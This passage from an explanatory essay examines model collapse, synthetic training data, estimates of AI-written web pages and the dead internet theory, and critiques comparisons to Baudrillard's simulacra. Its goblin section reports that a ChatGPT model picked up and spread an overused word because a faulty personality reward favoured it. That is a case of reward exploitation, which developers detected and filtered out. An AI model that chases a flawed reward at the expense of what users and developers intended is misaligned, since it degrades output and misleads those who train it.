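This seems to conflict with Dohmatob and colleagues' conclusion that any fixed share of synthetic data does lasting harm. The results differ because the source of synthetic data in Dohmatob and colleagues' setup has a permanent flaw, while Turgeman and Tirer refit the source every round on a pool that includes fresh real data, so its errors shrink.

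Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. The mean's error falls at the best possible rate when less than half of each batch is synthetic, but more slowly above half. At 90% synthetic, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many when all the data is real. Finding and removing synthetic data can therefore be worthwhile even where collapse is impossible.

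Turgeman and Tirer also retrained a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step, on small photographs. They varied the share of real photographs, and the results correlated with their theory. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports a similar tendency across studies of such models. Retraining on synthetic pictures alone reduces variety, and training is steadier when the first model is good and each round includes a meaningful share of real pictures. The review also describes an upper limit on the safe synthetic share that depends on the task, so a tiny real share may not be enough for these models, even though it was for the bell curve.

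A model can also learn from a different model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. In these networks, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from one that has no stable source of data. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can remain sound if its teacher is stable. This applies to the common practice of having a strong model write exercises for a weaker one, where the weaker model copies the stronger but the training need not form a loop.

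### Selection and frontier training

All these results treat synthetic data as a random sample of a model's output, but developers rarely use it unfiltered. A developer can ask a model for a hundred solutions to a programming problem, run each one against tests and keep only those that pass. The remaining solutions are better on average than the full set, because the tests supply information that the model's distribution lacked. *Escaping Collapse* (Babakniya, 2025) works out how much of this curation a language model needs to keep improving over many rounds, and notes that performance can plateau or collapse without it. The theory draws on boosting, a technique for combining weak learners into a strong one.

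Selection also risks losing the tails of the distribution. Tests that reject wrong programs can't restore an unusual correct one that the model never wrote. Where no objective test exists, as with style, the selector's preferences also shape the data.

One remedy is to add variety deliberately. According to documents that *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) cites, Nvidia builds synthetic "personas", descriptions of imaginary people that it aligns with real-world distributions, and uses them in training its Nemotron models. The real statistics serve as outside data that constrains who appears in the synthetic text, but they can't guarantee that what these people say is realistic.

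None of these studies traces a general decline in a frontier model to recursive training. Turgeman and Tirer start from the premise that generative models continue to improve dramatically while the web fills with their output. This improvement is strong evidence against predictions that mixed web data would soon make new models useless, but it doesn't prove that recursion is harmless, because better algorithms, more computing power and careful filtering could hide some damage.

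### ChatGPT's goblins

Recycled output can also matter on a small scale. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The pattern grew stronger with GPT-5.4 and was obvious by the spring.

OpenAI found that the main cause was "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the rate per response was nearly 80 times as high as elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training favours those that score well. The reward for sounding nerdy gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The habit then spread to answers without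 the Nerdy instructions.

Recursion came in at the next step. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers contained the creatures, some of these answers became examples for fine-tuning, and the model grew more comfortable with the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and the investigators also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

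OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered that personality. This is consistent with GPT-5.5 learning the habit from earlier models' answers in its training data, but the reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the two explanations.

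This case doesn't fit Shumailov and colleagues' sense of model collapse well. Their process starts with random omissions and makes rare things rarer. Here a biased reward made a rare word common, and the model's general performance did not decline. The case is closer to the amplification of artefacts from earlier models, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues list among the meanings of "collapse". Engineers also found the cause and could filter for it, which would be much harder if thousands of words had disappeared unnoticed.

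### Variety lost without recursion

A model's prose can acquire the sameness typical of chatbots without any training on another model's text, though people often cite that sameness as a sign of model collapse. In preference training, people or another model compare answers, and developers adjust the language model towards the kind that is preferred. Suppose raters prefer a cheerful opening to a dry one 55% of the time. A model trained only to maximise its chance of being preferred will always open cheerfully, even though raters chose the dry opening 45% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which softens the effect.

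In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays with GPT-3, with InstructGPT (a version OpenAI trained on human feedback), or with no model. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike, whereas GPT-3 had no significant effect. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that a loss of diversity is "happening now", and they want researchers to give it more attention than the catastrophic scenarios.

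The two processes can still reinforce each other. If people post the more uniform essays online and a company trains its next model on them, that model starts from narrower data even before raters give any preferences. Keeping the old human text would limit the damage from training on these essays, but it wouldn't stop people from posting them.

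## The dead internet theory and the claim that simulacra are replacing the real

How much machine-written text people have already put online matters to a broader argument about AI and Baudrillard. Commentators seldom spell it out, but it has three premises:

1. Machine-made content is displacing human content on the internet.
2. Models trained on this content lose the original.
3. This is what Baudrillard meant by simulacra replacing the real.

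### A forum post from 2021

The first premise is older than ChatGPT. Freetrade's *The dead internet theory* recounts that in January 2021 an anonymous poster called IlluminatiPirate published an essay, "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet Is Fake", on Agora Road, a small online forum. The poster found the internet empty compared with about 2007 and held that bots and AI had for years produced much of what looked like human activity. Thred's *What is the dead internet theory and is it real* quotes the poster accusing the US government of the "gaslighting of the entire world population".

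The theory therefore combines a claim about quantity with a claim about intent. Researchers can test the first. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many web pages contain text that a language model wrote or edited. Its figures imply a share of only about 2% in December 2021. At least for text on web pages, the theory was wrong when the poster proposed it.

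Counting machine-written text cannot refute the theory's claim about intent. If detectors find little such text, a believer can say that the government hides it well, and if they find a lot, that the operation is succeeding. Governments do run bot campaigns, but isolated campaigns are poor evidence that a single plan emptied the internet of people.

Ordinary commercial motives explain much of the same material. The usual example is "Shrimp Jesus", AI-generated pictures merging Jesus with shrimps that spread on Facebook in 2024. People who run Facebook pages post such pictures to get likes and comments, because a large following is worth money. The Conversation's *The dead internet theory makes eerie claims about an AI-run web* argues that social media companies could remove large amounts of bot activity if they chose to. If so, their neglect would be enough to explain why so much remains.

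### Counting pages

The most widely quoted recent figure comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The study used 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that AI developers also use. A detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages from July 2026. Among pages published since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the share was 35%.

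The second figure covers only pages whose code gives a publication date. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology, these make up 10% to 15% of a sample and are not a random selection. The 35% is therefore based on at most about 1,500 pages. If dated pages were typical, the two figures would imply that only a little over a quarter of the July snapshot dates from after ChatGPT's launch. If the true share is higher, dated pages must contain AI text more often than undated ones.

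Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 samples | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
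|---|---|---|
| English-language | 10% | 32.8% |
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

(Pew's figures cover English-language pages only. Visokay and colleagues' figures for .com, .org, .edu and .gov cover all languages, and their English figure leaves out bilingual pages.)

Both studies use Common Crawl and the same detector, Open Pangram, yet their estimates differ threefold. Visokay and colleagues exclude pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and other unusable captures, which together make up about 42% of the archive. But even if none of that material contained AI text, excluding it would raise Pew's 10% to only about 17%.

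Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the two teams treat the detector's mistakes. If a detector catches half of all machine-written pages, wrongly flags 1% of the others, and flags 10% of a sample, the true share is about 18%. Pew reports the share the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues correct for both kinds of mistake, using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when almost any flag must have been a false alarm. They also strip menus and other boilerplate from each page before testing it. The correction makes their estimate of the true share better than Pew's, though its accuracy depends on how closely the test texts resemble the web.

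Detectors still make many mistakes. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT as machine-written. When Pew ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the same company, the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. But because people wrote most of the pages, two detectors that flagged pages at random, at the same rates, would agree on about 90%. Visokay and colleagues used another detector, Binoculars, only for English because it caught just 15% of the machine-written text in their non-English test.

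Researchers can correct for such errors across millions of pages, but not when judging a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

Studies of new material give higher figures, partly because they count different things. Pew cites work by Dolezal and colleagues, who found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) reports that the marketing firm Graphite found AI now writes as many online articles as people do. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by generated text, cites a count by the search-marketing company Ahrefs in which 74% of new pages "include AI content".

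Visokay and colleagues note that Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles has stayed roughly level since early 2025, while their own estimate of the machine-written share of all pages has risen faster than before. Both can be true, because if machines write half of all new articles every year, the machine-written share of the whole web keeps rising towards half as new articles join the old ones.

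None of this quite establishes that AI writing is replacing human writing. A shopkeeper who writes a page and asks a chatbot to tidy it adds to the AI total, although the content is still the shopkeeper's. The machine-written share can also rise without any human pages disappearing, because people are adding machine-written ones.

### Traffic, readers and training data

Some figures cited in discussions of the dead internet measure traffic, meaning requests to servers. Freetrade cites an estimate by the cybersecurity firm Imperva that automated traffic exceeded human traffic for the first time in 2024. But a program can request a page without writing anything, as the crawlers sent out by search engines and Common Crawl constantly do. Common Crawl, the archive behind both page counts, therefore adds to the bot traffic.

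Whether the activity around pictures like Shrimp Jesus is mostly human depends on whether one counts pictures, accounts or reactions. A single picture might come from one account and draw thousands of reactions, some from people and some from bots. The number of accounts doesn't show how many people are involved or how much they post, because one person can run a thousand accounts, and an account may post once a year or once a minute. Outsiders also find the share of bot accounts hard to estimate because the platforms hold the data.

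Page counts are also a poor measure of what people read. Visokay and colleagues sort websites by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites that link to them. It corresponds to the share of time someone following links at random would spend on each site. AI text appears on 11.6% of pages among the most-linked sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least-linked group, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two least-linked groups together account for about 79% of the growth since the end of 2021.

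Over the study period, the most-linked group held only 4% of pages but 30% of the total PageRank. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that weighting pages by PageRank would lower the overall share from 24% to between 15% and 21%. Even the weighted share wouldn't reflect what people actually read, because they arrive through search engines and social media feeds, return to a few favourite sites, and read many pages behind logins, which Common Crawl can't reach.

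The share of AI text in a training set could be lower or higher than any of these figures. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages from web archives, give some sources more weight than others, and add books and computer code. A filter that rejects spam will remove some AI text, but one that favours fluent, well-organised prose may keep more of it. A count of pages also gives a two-paragraph notice the same weight as a long manual, although the manual contributes many more words to training.

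### Who connects collapse with simulacra

The second premise holds only under certain conditions, mainly when synthetic data replace earlier data instead of being added to them, or when a persistently flawed source keeps supplying some of the data.

Commentators reach the third premise, or something close to it, by different routes. *Model Collapse* (Boutet de Monvel, 2026) discusses collapse itself and doesn't mention Baudrillard. It compares collapse to video feedback, which artists produced from the 1960s onwards by pointing a camera at its own monitor. The screen fills with shifting patterns that show nothing outside the circuit. Boutet de Monvel describes model collapse as a "recursive mirror" in which machine vision stops transmitting the world and "increasingly generates worlds from within".

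The paper's main example is Ègor Kraft's video *One and Infinite Chairs* (2023). Kraft asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for "a single chair on a white background" and trained each new version on pictures generated by the previous one. After six rounds, no trace of a chair remained, only abstract, noisy shapes. The title refers to Joseph Kosuth's 1965 work, in which visitors could compare a chair with its photograph and a dictionary definition.

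This sounds like Baudrillard's image without any relation to reality, but Boutet de Monvel draws nearly the opposite lesson, that generative models depend on a continuing supply of human material and can't maintain meaningful variety without it. If an image needed no original, removing the original would not degrade it. Boutet de Monvel also assumes that AI output already exceeds human content online, a share well above the quarter of pages that Visokay and colleagues estimate.

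An essay in *Artforum*, extracted in Briefly's *Recursive Resemblance*, takes a longer historical view. Longreads (2026) attributes what appears to be the same essay to Patrick R. Crowley. It too discusses model collapse directly, and it correctly notes that recursive training introduces increasingly improbable sequences, which many accounts miss, as well as crowding out rare material. The essay calls collapse "a kind of machinic death drive" and argues that basing representation on probability is "as old as the Western concept of representation itself". (The Greek words for a likeness, *eikōn*, and for what is probable, *eikos*, are related.) If that is right, collapse carries an old principle to an extreme, and generative models are less of a break with the past than talk of simulacra replacing the real suggests.

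Much of the commentary that relies on Baudrillard concerns AI output in general, especially pictures. *The medium is the mimicry* uses the term "simulacric retrieval" for making an image from a written prompt. In its account, the user steers through statistics, much as one queries a database, and so loses the discovery that comes from struggling with a material. This argument would apply equally to a model trained only on human paintings, so it doesn't address the effects of training AI on AI output.

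Gareth Price's blog essay *The great flattening* turns to Baudrillard's map and territory after arguing that AI processes all of culture as "equally weighted input", regardless of what came first. The claim about weighting isn't quite right, because a passage that appears on thousands of pages usually influences a model more than one that appears once, and developers weight their sources deliberately. The point about chronology is better, since a model can learn as readily from a pastiche as from the original.

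*Eating the Future* (Crawford, 2025) opens with AI-generated images of war. One shows a downed American F-35 fighter on strangely green, untouched grass. Another, a video made before any such strike had taken place, purports to show the American bombing of Tehran. In Baudrillard's precession, the model produces the reality. The Tehran video came before the bombing but didn't cause it, so it resembles precession only in its timing.

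Other readers of Baudrillard argue that, because of AI, how persuasive a text is no longer depends on where it came from. Some conclude that diaries, archives and photographs with a known history will become more valuable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the real has disappeared. Others describe AI as building simulacra out of simulacra. They mean that any language model recombines fragments of existing text, including text written by people, and are not referring to recursive training.

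### An original that is supposed to be gone

Researchers recognise collapse by comparing a model's output with the original data. Shumailov and colleagues, for instance, tested every generation on real Wikipedia text. This method assumes that the original still exists, in this case as stored data. Baudrillard says that no original remains for such a comparison. If he is right, nobody can say that the later models have lost anything.

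A Baudrillardian could reply that this "original" is only a dataset, and that it looks like reality because what followed is worse. Few people thought of the web of 2020, with its advertising and content farms, as an authentic record of human life. Warnings about polluted data make it look like one, much as Disneyland, in Baudrillard's account, makes the rest of America look real.

The TinyStories experiment supports this reply, because even its "real" stories were machine-generated. The reply is right that an original dataset need not be real in any deeper sense. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues didn't need the stories to be real in that sense to measure how far later models declined from that starting point.

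### Nonsense and conviction

A simulacrum is supposed to pass for the real or make it pointless to ask whether it is real. The fake F-35 passes for real until someone notices the grass. Models in advanced collapse, by contrast, produce lists of jackrabbits or pictures without a chair, which nobody mistakes for a reliable encyclopedia or a photograph.

Defenders of the comparison can make a stronger case from early collapse. A model that has lost a minority dialect or some little-known facts may still write fluently, and a reader who never knew about them won't notice the loss. On this view, the smooth, average text is the simulacrum, and the later nonsense shows only that the process has gone too far. But the dialect still has speakers, who could notice that the model no longer writes it.

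Another possible reply is that a simulacrum doesn't have to convince anyone. People can like a picture of Shrimp Jesus, or scroll past it, without believing that it depicts anything. It therefore fits Baudrillard's fourth phase, the image unrelated to any reality, better than the F-35 picture, which falsely depicts an event. However, nothing suggests that recursive training produced Shrimp Jesus. An image generator can make such a picture on the first attempt if someone asks for Jesus combined with shrimp, and page owners repeat whatever attracts attention. The example that fits Baudrillard best therefore doesn't support the second premise.

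### Human text was already representation

A Wikipedia article about a church is a description, and sometimes a wrong one. A model trained entirely on human writing therefore learns from descriptions of churches rather than from churches themselves. When synthetic text replaces human text, one set of signs replaces another, because the real was never in the training data.

Baudrillard would probably agree, since he found hyperreality in opinion polls and theme parks long before anyone trained a language model on the web. But if simulacra had already replaced the real by 1981, model collapse can't be how they are replacing it now, which is awkward for the commentators.

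A better reply is that someone who visits the church can fix the article, and the next model can learn from the corrected version. In a closed chain of models that learn only from one another's output, nobody checks the text against the world, which removes one way the world can affect it. The problem is a matter of degree, because people can still make corrections when they check machine-written articles before posting them.

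Models may also be changing how people write, much as Baudrillard thought polls shape the opinions they report. On pages published since ChatGPT's launch, Bestvater and colleagues found about twice as many em dashes in 2026 as in early 2023, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" had become nearly three times as common. Machine-written pages must account for some of the increase. But if people are also picking up these habits from chatbots, developers who keep only human writing will still collect the models' patterns in their next training set. Pew's counts combine all the pages, whoever wrote them, so they can't show how much of the change comes from people.
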